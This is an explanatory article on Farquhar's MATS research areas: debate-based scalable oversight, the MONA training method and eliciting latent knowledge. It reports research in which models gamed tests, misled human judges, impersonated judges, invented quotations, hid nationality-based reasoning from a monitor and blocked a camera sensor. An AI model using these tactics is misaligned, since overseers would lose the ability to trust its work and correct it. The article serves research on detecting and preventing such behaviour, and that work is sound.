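# Sebastian Farquhar's MATS project ideas: scalable oversight, MONA and eliciting what language models know

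## What did Farquhar propose to work on at MATS, and why these three areas?

Sebastian Farquhar is a senior research scientist on the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do, and alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Farquhar offered to mentor newer researchers in three areas through MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. The first is scalable oversight, which covers methods for judging AI work that a person could not judge well unaided. The second is MONA, a training method that counters multi-step reward hacking, in which a model's early actions set up a later reward that it has not earned. The third is knowledge elicitation, which means getting from a large language model what it knows rather than what it is inclined to say. The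 full text of his description was not available, so the specific projects, the fellows he sought and the cohort are unknown.

On his MATS mentor page, Farquhar gives his main professional goal as reducing the expected harm of catastrophically bad outcomes from AGI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so the goal makes sense even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is improbable. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who heads the team, described catastrophic misalignment as plausible but unlikely. Farquhar is also an associate fellow at OATML, a machine learning group at the University of Oxford, where he works with Yarin Gal. He was a core contributor to Google DeepMind's general statement of its approach to AGI safety (Brown-Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2025).

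### MATS and its streams

MATS started in late 2021 as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. It had supported 213 scholars by spring 2024, and it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026, its largest cohort up to then. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. The first autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December, and MATS offered each fellow in it $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 for computing.

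Fellows work full time for ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley or, less often, London. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, usually write a research plan midway through, and present their results at a symposium. Those who show promise can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one.

A stream is a MATS research agenda led by one or more mentors, who guide fellows through related projects. Applicants first choose among tracks, which are broad areas such as Theory or Policy & Governance, and then apply to streams within them. Work on scalable oversight usually falls in the Empirical track, which MATS defines by its method (running machine learning experiments on real models) rather than by agenda.

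Mentors write their own stream descriptions, and some specify the projects in much more detail than others. On MATS's *AI Oversight + Control* page, David Lindner, a colleague of Farquhar's and a co-author of the MONA paper, listed five project areas and recommended that most applicants pick from them. He told applicants to expect to spend at least 80% of their time on code and experiments. On MATS's *He He* page, He He of New York University sets the scope as reward hacking and the monitoring of long agent runs, and lets fellows propose their own projects within it. Either way, time limits what a fellow can attempt. Ten weeks is enough for a bounded experiment on an existing method, but Lindner warned that most of his projects would need time beyond the main phase.

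### Cohorts and papers

It is uncertain which cohort Farquhar's stream belonged to. The Summer 2024 track list includes Lindner under oversight and control but does not include Farquhar. The oversight track page lists Lindner, Samuel Albanie and Scott Emmons, all of Google DeepMind, but not Farquhar. He is also missing from the list of confirmed Winter 2026 mentors that MATS had online in July 2025, which includes Lindner, Emmons and Neel Nanda.

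He could still have mentored. The Winter 2026 list was an early one, and mentors could join after it. In one of their Autumn 2026 descriptions on MATS, Google DeepMind's mentors also say they expect a joint round of project selection, with more than one mentor on some projects. A researcher could therefore help supervise a project without heading a stream.

The same caution applies to papers. The gallery that MATS (2025) published for its Summer 2025 cohort of 98 scholars and 57 mentors lists no project with Farquhar as mentor. Several projects are close to his areas. Alex Turner supervised two that reduced reward hacking by changing the prompts used in training, and Fabien Roger of Anthropic supervised one on drawing truthful answers from models without human labels. Roger's team went on to test existing techniques against three realistic difficulties and found that none performed reliably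 on all three. Their paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), takes up an objection that Farquhar and colleagues had raised in 2023. Farquhar's work clearly influenced the paper, but the credit goes to MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, under another mentor.

As far as the paper shows, MONA did not come out of the stream either. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) lists Google DeepMind as the affiliation of all seven authors. One of them, Caleb Biddulph, was a MATS fellow in the summer after the paper appeared, but he worked with Micah Carroll on a different project. So no paper can safely be attributed to Farquhar's stream.

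### Reward, overseers and reward hacking

The three areas share a starting point in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. A system (the agent) takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. When a task takes many steps, ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it as well as its own. The usual quantity is the return,

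G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 1, an action that earns nothing now but makes a large reward possible ten steps later gets almost full credit for it. Agents learn to plan this way.

The rules of a board game determine the reward, but somebody has to judge the quality of a legal memo or a large change to a program. The overseer is the person or AI system that judges a model's behaviour and supplies its training signal. The overseer's score is a proxy for what the designers want, and it can differ from what they actually want. Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

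Sophie Bridgers, who works on the same Google DeepMind team and previously studied loophole-seeking in people, gives a household example in *Scalable Oversight* (2024). A parent tells a child that there should be nothing on the floor when the parent comes back, and returns to find every toy piled on the bed. The child has followed the instruction but missed its point. The parent can see the trick and penalize it next time. Suppose instead that the child asks for a large blanket in the afternoon, because it is cold, and hides the toys under it in the evening. The request looks harmless at the time, and becomes part of a hack only when the child later uses the blanket to hide the toys. A parent who judges by how tidy the room looks ends up rewarding both steps.

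Human judgement as a source of reward has a further weakness, which a line of arithmetic brings out. Suppose the overseer either approves or rejects each answer. The share of answers that win approval is

P(approve) = P(right) × P(approve | right) + P(wrong) × P(approve | wrong).

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and an overseer approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The overseer then approves 66% of all answers (0.54 + 0.12). Training can raise that rate by making the model right more often or by making its wrong answers more persuasive. If the overseer comes to approve 55% of wrong answers, approval rises to 76% with no gain in accuracy. To reach 76% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right about 77% of the time. The reward is the same either way, so the training signal doesn't favour accuracy over persuasion. Where the model knows more than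 the overseer, persuasion may well be easier.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which MATS counts among the work of its Summer 2024 cohort, provides experimental support for this. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested models before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a standard way of training models on people's ratings. They gave human judges typically three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, then compared the verdicts with known answers. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers, the last term in the equation above, rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

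The judges in that study were hurried and had no help. A person with a day to spend, or with a program that tests the code, would presumably accept fewer wrong answers. But more time only helps up to a point. Jan Leike, who has co-led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress lets models do harder and harder tasks but doesn't let people reliably evaluate harder ones. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where models can do tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. The argument doesn't apply to every task, since a computer can check a formal proof however hard it was to find, but there is no such checker for most advice, research planning and strategy.

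Even people who work on the problem disagree about how much danger follows. In the same December 2025 interview, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin distinguished two worries. One is misgeneralisation, where a model carries the wrong lesson from training into new situations. The other, held by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, is that inaccurate feedback will accidentally teach AI systems to deceive people. Shah thought such arguments establish what could plausibly happen but have significant holes as arguments about what is likely. Farquhar's areas bear most directly on the worry about inaccurate feedback. Better ratings alone would not stop a model from generalising badly, though a reliable way to find out what it knows might reveal that it had.

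### What each area would fix

The published papers suggest why the three areas belong together, but this is an inference, not Farquhar's own account of why he chose them.

Scalable oversight tries to improve the judgement itself, which in the arithmetic above means lowering the chance that the overseer approves a wrong answer. Leike hopes that AI systems can help people evaluate what other AI systems do. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. But the helpers are AI systems too, so they may share the errors they should be catching or argue well for the wrong side. Albanie, describing his own MATS stream on the subject, wrote that there was relatively limited evidence on whether and where such protocols give a signal that people can trust.

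MONA changes how training uses the overseer's judgement, without improving the overseer's ability to spot bad behaviour. In their blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah consider a case in which developers know that an AI system will do bad things, but also know that they won't be able to tell when. They say that developers can still prevent the behaviour in particular cases. The method trains each action only on its own immediate reward, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will turn out to be. A later success therefore doesn't increase the reward for the step that set it up. In the household example, the reward for requesting a blanket depends on what the parent thinks of the request in the afternoon, and not on the praise in the evening.

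MONA still requires good judgement from the overseer. *MONA* (2025) presents the method as reducing the problem of multi-step reward hacking to the simpler one of single-step reward hacking, but an overseer who can be fooled by one persuasive answer will still reward it. Scalable oversight is meant to address this remaining problem, so the two areas complement each other.

Knowledge elicitation addresses the cause of the problem, which is that the model may know something the overseer does not. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group, illustrated this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing the actions it predicts will have the best consequences, while its owner watches through a camera. Some actions could look good on camera but be bad. The system's predictions may contain the information the owner needs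 to recognize those actions, so the natural remedy is to ask the system.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why it is hard to train a model to answer truthfully. One model might learn to report what is true, and another to report what its questioner believes is true. If the questioner's beliefs contain mistakes, training rewards the second model for repeating them. If the questioner makes no mistakes on the training questions, both models give the same answers, so training favors neither. Their answers then differ only on questions where people do not know the answer, which are the ones that matter.

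Researchers have therefore tried to read the answer from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, with a small classifier called a probe. If probes worked, the overseer could use their findings to improve the judgements that both scalable oversight and MONA depend on. Wen and colleagues tried probing their own misleading models. Probes that could detect deception researchers had deliberately built in did not generalise to deception that emerged from ordinary training.

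## Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system?

A weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system in some settings, though fewer than early results suggested. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers over several rounds of replies, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so training should make each debater better at convincing the judge and at exposing the other's mistakes.

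A made-up example shows how this could save a judge time. One debater, Alice, claims that eight invoices add up to $8,000, when the true total is $7,900, and the judge has time to open only one. Alice has to give a subtotal for each half, and she says each is $4,000. Since the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. The other debater, Bob, has read all eight invoices and points to a half with an error. Alice splits that half into two pairs at $2,000 each, Bob points to a wrong pair, and Alice splits it into two invoices at $1,000 each. Bob names one, and the judge opens it and finds $900. Three halvings and one check were enough to show that the total was wrong, and with 1,024 invoices it would take ten halvings and one check. If Alice had told the truth, any invoice Bob chose would have matched her figure.

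Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises it as showing that perfect play would let a judge with limited time verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

Most disputes don't break down into sums, and real debaters don't play perfectly. Where the theorem doesn't apply, debate relies on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than truths, because a liar's opponent has real flaws to point to. Whether that holds for a particular judge has to be tested by experiment.

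### Debate against a single adviser

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human ratings, where the judge hears only one side. The experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

In the 2018 paper's experiments, debaters revealed information about an image to help a limited judge classify it. In a harder test in 2022, debates of one or two turns failed to help people answer questions about long stories. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024, with judges who could not see the story. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes tests of this kind, in which the stories run to 5,000 to 8,000 words and debaters can back their claims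 with certified quotations. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in such work. Guessing between two answers would give 50%. Khan's team also found that debate helped weaker models acting as judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

Google DeepMind's experiments from the same year were less encouraging. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used language models as judges and extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and problems that mix text with images. They also added a baseline in which the judge answers alone. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on the new tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone, and it could lower accuracy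 if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

A judge who can't see the story lacks facts, and two opponents with an incentive to quote whatever helps them will supply many of those facts. But quotations don't provide the ability a judge needs to solve a problem that is already in full view. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that some of debate's early gains may therefore have come from finding evidence and not from better checking. Scalable oversight is mainly about gaps in ability, but judges can lack information outside experiments too. A single attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), so anyone judging that work quickly would see only part of it.

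Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. They paired a stronger model with a weaker judge in five combinations, using competitive programming problems and abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was right. In the consultancy baseline, the adviser defended its own answer, because forcing it to defend an answer it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak. Debate still raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs, though in one of them the gain was only 7 points under a simpler prompt. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

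In the pairs where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving wrong answers is the error that rewards persuasion in training. Unlike the other pairs, these had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable ones. A single critique produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

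### Flaws that an honest debater cannot find

In the invoice example, Bob knew where the error was. Suppose instead that he knows from a bank statement that the total is wrong, but has not had time to read the invoices. He must then guess which half to challenge at each step, and he finds the one wrong invoice only one time in eight. With 1,024 invoices, his chance falls to one in 1,024, and Alice's false claim almost always survives.

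Beth Barnes described this weakness, the obfuscated-arguments problem, in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into sub-claims so that the opponent doesn't have enough computing power to find the flaw. In Guan and Hou's example, a debater supports a simple arithmetic claim with sub-claims about prime numbers, which may be harder to check than the original claim. The honest debater can lose even when it knows the argument is flawed. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument that nobody has verified, because some of them are correct.

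*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different game. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks the sub-claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats on that sub-claim until it reaches one simple enough for a trusted judge to check. The prover is rewarded for showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

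The estimator, Bob, no longer has to find the flaw. If he thinks that one of eight sub-claims is false but doesn't know which, he can give each a probability of 7/8. If Alice doesn't know either, she has no obvious sub-claim on which to prove him wrong.

Under the guarantee, a prover can expect to gain by making correct claims and breaking them down properly, and to lose by making false claims or breaking them down badly. The second part requires the estimator's probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true. The proof also assumes that it takes a manageable number of steps to get down to claims the judge can check, that the estimator plays its best response to the prover, and that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the conclusion much.

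Stability is a demanding requirement. If a proof has 100 independent steps and each is certain, the whole proof is certain, but if each is 99% likely to be right, the whole proof is only about 37% likely to be right. The invoice total is also unstable, because a single wrong figure makes it false. The guarantee fits arguments with some redundancy, where several lines of support would each survive a small doubt.

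Guan and Hou trained models with the protocol on questions about long stories, but it failed because the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn through training, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence against scale is thin, because they started from a model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Without training, it sometimes failed to output a valid probability. The theory assumes players that come close to their best strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how capable models would do.

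### Judges with predictable errors

A judge who is rarely wrong on average can still be wrong on nearly every question a dishonest debater picks, because the debaters choose what the judge examines. For example, a judge might misread one invoice in a hundred. If Bob knows which invoices the judge misreads, he can lead the debate to one of them and beat an honest Alice nearly every time.

Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reported at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. The paper behind the talk is probably *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues say that paper argues, largely on theoretical grounds, that systematic errors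 could let dishonest debaters win and that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk. An earlier post from the institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for protocols that would still work when a judge is wrong on some small fraction of questions and nobody knows which ones.

People have biases that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that anchors the reader. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The sample was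 too small to confirm an effect for any single trick. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the result shows the effect of targeted manipulation, not how often debaters would come up with it.

Liu and colleagues also report that people judged correctly 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, against 41% when it spoke second. That gap is harder to interpret because the study used four stories and fixed the speaking order within each, so each order was tested on a different pair of stories.

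Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts out mistaken. They chose little-known scientific and technological topics and made sure that about half of their human judges held a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy with consultancy was about 50%.

Debate was less reliable for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no clear change when the researchers gave them no starting belief. The models could probably already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate could add little.

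The same experiments tested juries. Human juries did best when votes were weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, using seven copies of the same model instead of three didn't reliably improve accuracy, and discussion among identical copies tended to spread the majority's view whether or not it was right. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on those panels also had different assigned personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

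### Training on the judge's verdicts

All of these studies except Guan and Hou's measured debates between models that had not trained against the judge in question. In training, the important quantity is how much more reward a debater gets for telling the truth than for deceiving. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, two of them as MATS fellows, built a benchmark for oversight protocols around this idea in 2025. Their metric, the agent score difference, measures how much a protocol favours truth-telling over deception. As a rough illustration, the overseer in the earlier approval example favours right answers by 60 percentage points (90% minus 30%), but by only 35 once the model becomes more persuasive. A common measure should let researchers compare debate with quite different protocols, which the team argues was not possible with earlier experiments.

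The most direct test of trained debate is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes for her, and Bob's is the remaining share. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

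Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as expected. She learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and was doing so about 90% of the time before training was a third complete. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers, though that percentage relies on a single run with the true answers. The team considers the stability more important than the two extra points, since on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

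Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's solutions, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words on his critiques fixed this, but it may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict it.

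In their blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty matters less than it seems, because developers would deploy only the model that writes Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible regardless of the facts. This argument holds only if Bob's false objections don't lead the judge to reward worse answers. On mathematics problems, they mostly didn't. This has not been tested on open-ended research or questions of taste, where there is no answer key to settle an objection.

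### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls this line of work amplified oversight. It aims to provide feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to think it over. Debate is one way to approach that standard, and MONA also depends on good feedback. Google DeepMind's 2025 statement of its approach to AGI safety, to which Farquhar contributed, describes two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first, which includes amplified oversight, is to try to produce an aligned model by giving it accurate feedback and training it to behave well in unfamiliar situations. The second is to use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway.

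In practice the judge may be an AI system. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. The mixed results for AI judges are therefore a more serious problem than they would be if people judged every debate.

The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists three things debate would also need: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and some guarantee that training explores enough of the possible strategies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If eight experiments share a faulty dataset, checking one of them settles little, whereas checking one of eight invoices can settle a dispute over their total.

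Debate also works only if both systems try to win. Two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton would start debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

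## Can short-sighted training prevent multi-step reward hacking?

MONA changes how training uses an overseer's judgement, whereas debate tries to improve that judgement. In three small environments, MONA prevented multi-step hacks that ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) produced. No developer appears to have reported using it on a frontier model, and how well it prevents hacking depends heavily on where the overseer's approval comes from.

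In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary for the high return. The child's blanket trick fits this definition.

### How credit reaches an early action

Ordinary RL credits each action with the discounted rewards that follow it. In a three-step task with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a single reward of 1 at the last step, the first action gets credit of 0.9² = 0.81. Training reinforces that action even if nobody understands how it helped.

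This is how RL finds plans that surprise experts. The 37th move the Go program AlphaGo made in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a plan that wins is good even if it is baffling. When the reward might be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score could be either brilliant or a bad plan that the reward fails to penalise.

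MONA chooses each action to maximise only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where sᵢ is the current state and aᵢ the action. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This amounts to setting γ to 0 and adding approval to the reward.

The method needs both short-sighted training and approval. A short-sighted agent trained without approval has no reason to learn preparatory work that is useful only later. If the agent is trained to maximize its total reward over all steps, approval just adds to that total, and the agent does best by looking good at each step while also setting up the late reward.

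An invented example shows the difference. An agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its final reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. Honest tests earn approval of 0.8 and lead to later success of 0.6. Trivial tests earn approval of 0.2 and lead to later success of 1.0. With γ set to 1, the first action gets this much credit:

| Tests | Ordinary RL on the outcome | MONA | MONA with approval copied from the outcome |
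|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Ordinary RL favours the trivial tests, while MONA favours the honest ones. In the last column, the overseer waits for the program's score and uses it as approval. This brings the late reward back into the calculation, so training favours the trivial tests again.

Adding approval to ordinary RL doesn't reliably prevent the hack. If approval has weight w, honest tests get a total reward of 0.8w + 0.6 and trivial tests get 0.2w + 1.0, so honest tests score higher only when w is above two-thirds. A developer would have to know how much reward the hack gets to choose a safe weight. Under MONA, honest tests score higher at any positive weight because the 1.0 isn't counted.

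Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general result with a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which others. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward in its training objective. In ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state and reward, but under MONA they stop at the current step. One remaining path runs through the approval, so the agent still has a reason to make an action look better than it is.

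### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments where ordinary RL could learn a multi-step hack. In each environment, ordinary RL and MONA received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The first environment resembles the invented example. The agent, a small Google language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a short Python problem and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward when it passed those tests. One problem asks whether a triangle is isosceles. If every test used an isosceles triangle, all ten could be correct, and a program that always answered "true" would pass them.

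Agents trained with ordinary RL learned to write tests of roughly this kind. They earned more reward than MONA agents, but their programs did worse on high-quality tests kept out of training. The pattern held across ten training runs for each method. MONA agents also tried the hack during training, but didn't learn it.

The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already so good at these problems that the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer so that RL could improve its performance. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

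The encoded-reasoning experiment used the same model on synthetic loan applications. With ordinary RL, the model learned to use applicants' nationality without alerting a monitor and scored almost perfectly. The model trained with MONA scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

The third environment is a small grid game about tampering with a sensor. An agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera points at the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box delivered. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes.

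The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent delivered one box, but with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera. The test calculated approval from how successful a well-behaved agent would be from each position, so the overseer's foresight was perfect. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. But a developer who can't detect hacking would struggle to find that horizon, because the measured reward wouldn't show where the safe range ends.

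The team also trained neural networks on the game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the team's released data. The ordinary RL agent hacked in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA training also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

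These results are good evidence that the mechanism works as the mathematics predicts, but weaker evidence about real agents, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the only long task was a toy game with ideal approval. The researchers also tried an auction environment, where they expected ordinary RL to teach two agents to fix prices, but the agents didn't learn to do so, which left no hack for MONA to prevent.

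### Where approval comes from

The overseer must give approval without checking what the action eventually leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested breaking this rule in the loan environment. After each first step, they had a frozen model finish the task and used its score as approval. Because the frozen model wasn't learning, the agent couldn't coordinate with its own later behaviour, but the agent learned to influence the frozen model instead, and the hack returned.

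Farquhar and his co-authors describe a range of options for rewarding an action, from pure judgement to pure outcome. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is also the most restrictive option, because the overseer must be able to complete the plan. A looser standard is to estimate how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. At the pure-outcome end, the overseer plays out the whole task and passes back the final reward, which amounts to ordinary RL.

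A more accurate forecast can make approval worse. Suppose the overseer in the invented example opened a prediction market on the program's final score. Well-informed traders would predict a score of 1.0 for the trivial tests, and the overseer would approve the hack without recognising it. Similarly, one of the paper's theorems shows that MONA finds the best possible policy (rule for choosing actions) if approval perfectly predicts the reward that the best policy would go on to earn. If the reward can be hacked, that policy may itself be a hack. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan makes sense to the overseer rather than how well it will score.

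An overseer who judges badly is still a problem. In the comments on the *MONA* blog post, a reader asked whether an agent trained this way to use a computer would learn to impress its judges and become useless at real tasks. The reply was that a weak agent would more likely be inefficient. An overseer might carelessly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the goal is to book a table, but would then see the mistake and approve going back. The reply also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which seems safe and would prevent many simple errors. This is reasonable for a restaurant booking, where people can tell that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't help much with a research plan whose flaws stay hidden for months.

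Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that the agent could explain why its plan is good, so the overseer would only have to check the explanation. He thought explanations alone might help a lot, though debate could help the overseer further. But the paper acknowledges that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely, since a persuasive one can win approval for a bad action.

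### What MONA gives up and leaves unsolved

Short-sighted training does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming environment, some agents wrote a long chain of "if" statements that recognised each test and returned its expected answer. A penalty on long programs removed the incentive to do this, but the penalty was separate from the short-sighted training and addressed a hack the researchers could see.

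The MONA paper argues that single-step reward hacking is still an easier problem than the multi-step kind. A single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation, and developers can make steps small enough to limit the damage each can do. It is uncertain how small the steps need to be; one step in the experiment was an entire program. The paper concedes that the safe step size could be a severe constraint for a far more capable agent.

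MONA also stops agents from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, because a human overseer would probably have rated it poorly. The agent can still exceed human performance. If approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert and may do better. It can also work faster than a person, or find a new plan and explain it. Another reader asked whether the overseer might as well choose the actions itself. An author replied that training had improved the agents' true performance in both language-model environments. In the programming task, however, the overseer had an advantage, because only the agent had instructions to program badly.

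MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary RL, since it doesn't maximise the total. This makes it hard to choose between them, because developers can see the lower reward but may not be able to see the harm MONA prevents. A trustworthy test kept out of training could show which method is better, but MONA is meant for cases where such tests may not exist.

Even with perfect optimisation, an agent can fall into a hack by accident if the first step happens to be the one that looks best to the overseer. Performance also doesn't vary with horizon as regularly as the grid game suggests. In one decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. David Lindner, who led the theoretical work, discusses such cases in episode 43 of the AXRP podcast (2025), which also covers MONA's failures and its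 effect on capability.

A deeper objection is that short-sighted training can still produce an agent that thinks long-term. If approval depends on an action's long-term consequences, an agent can earn more reward by predicting them. In their blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that such an agent might then choose an action that commits its future selves to its own goals, a concern they trace largely to Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this, but its goals could differ from its reward. Farquhar and his co-authors consider this a reasonable concern but not an inevitable outcome.

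### An overseer that has to learn

In the original grid game, approval came from an exact calculation. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with approval learned from examples. One small classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it was part of a hack. Approval was the difference between the two.

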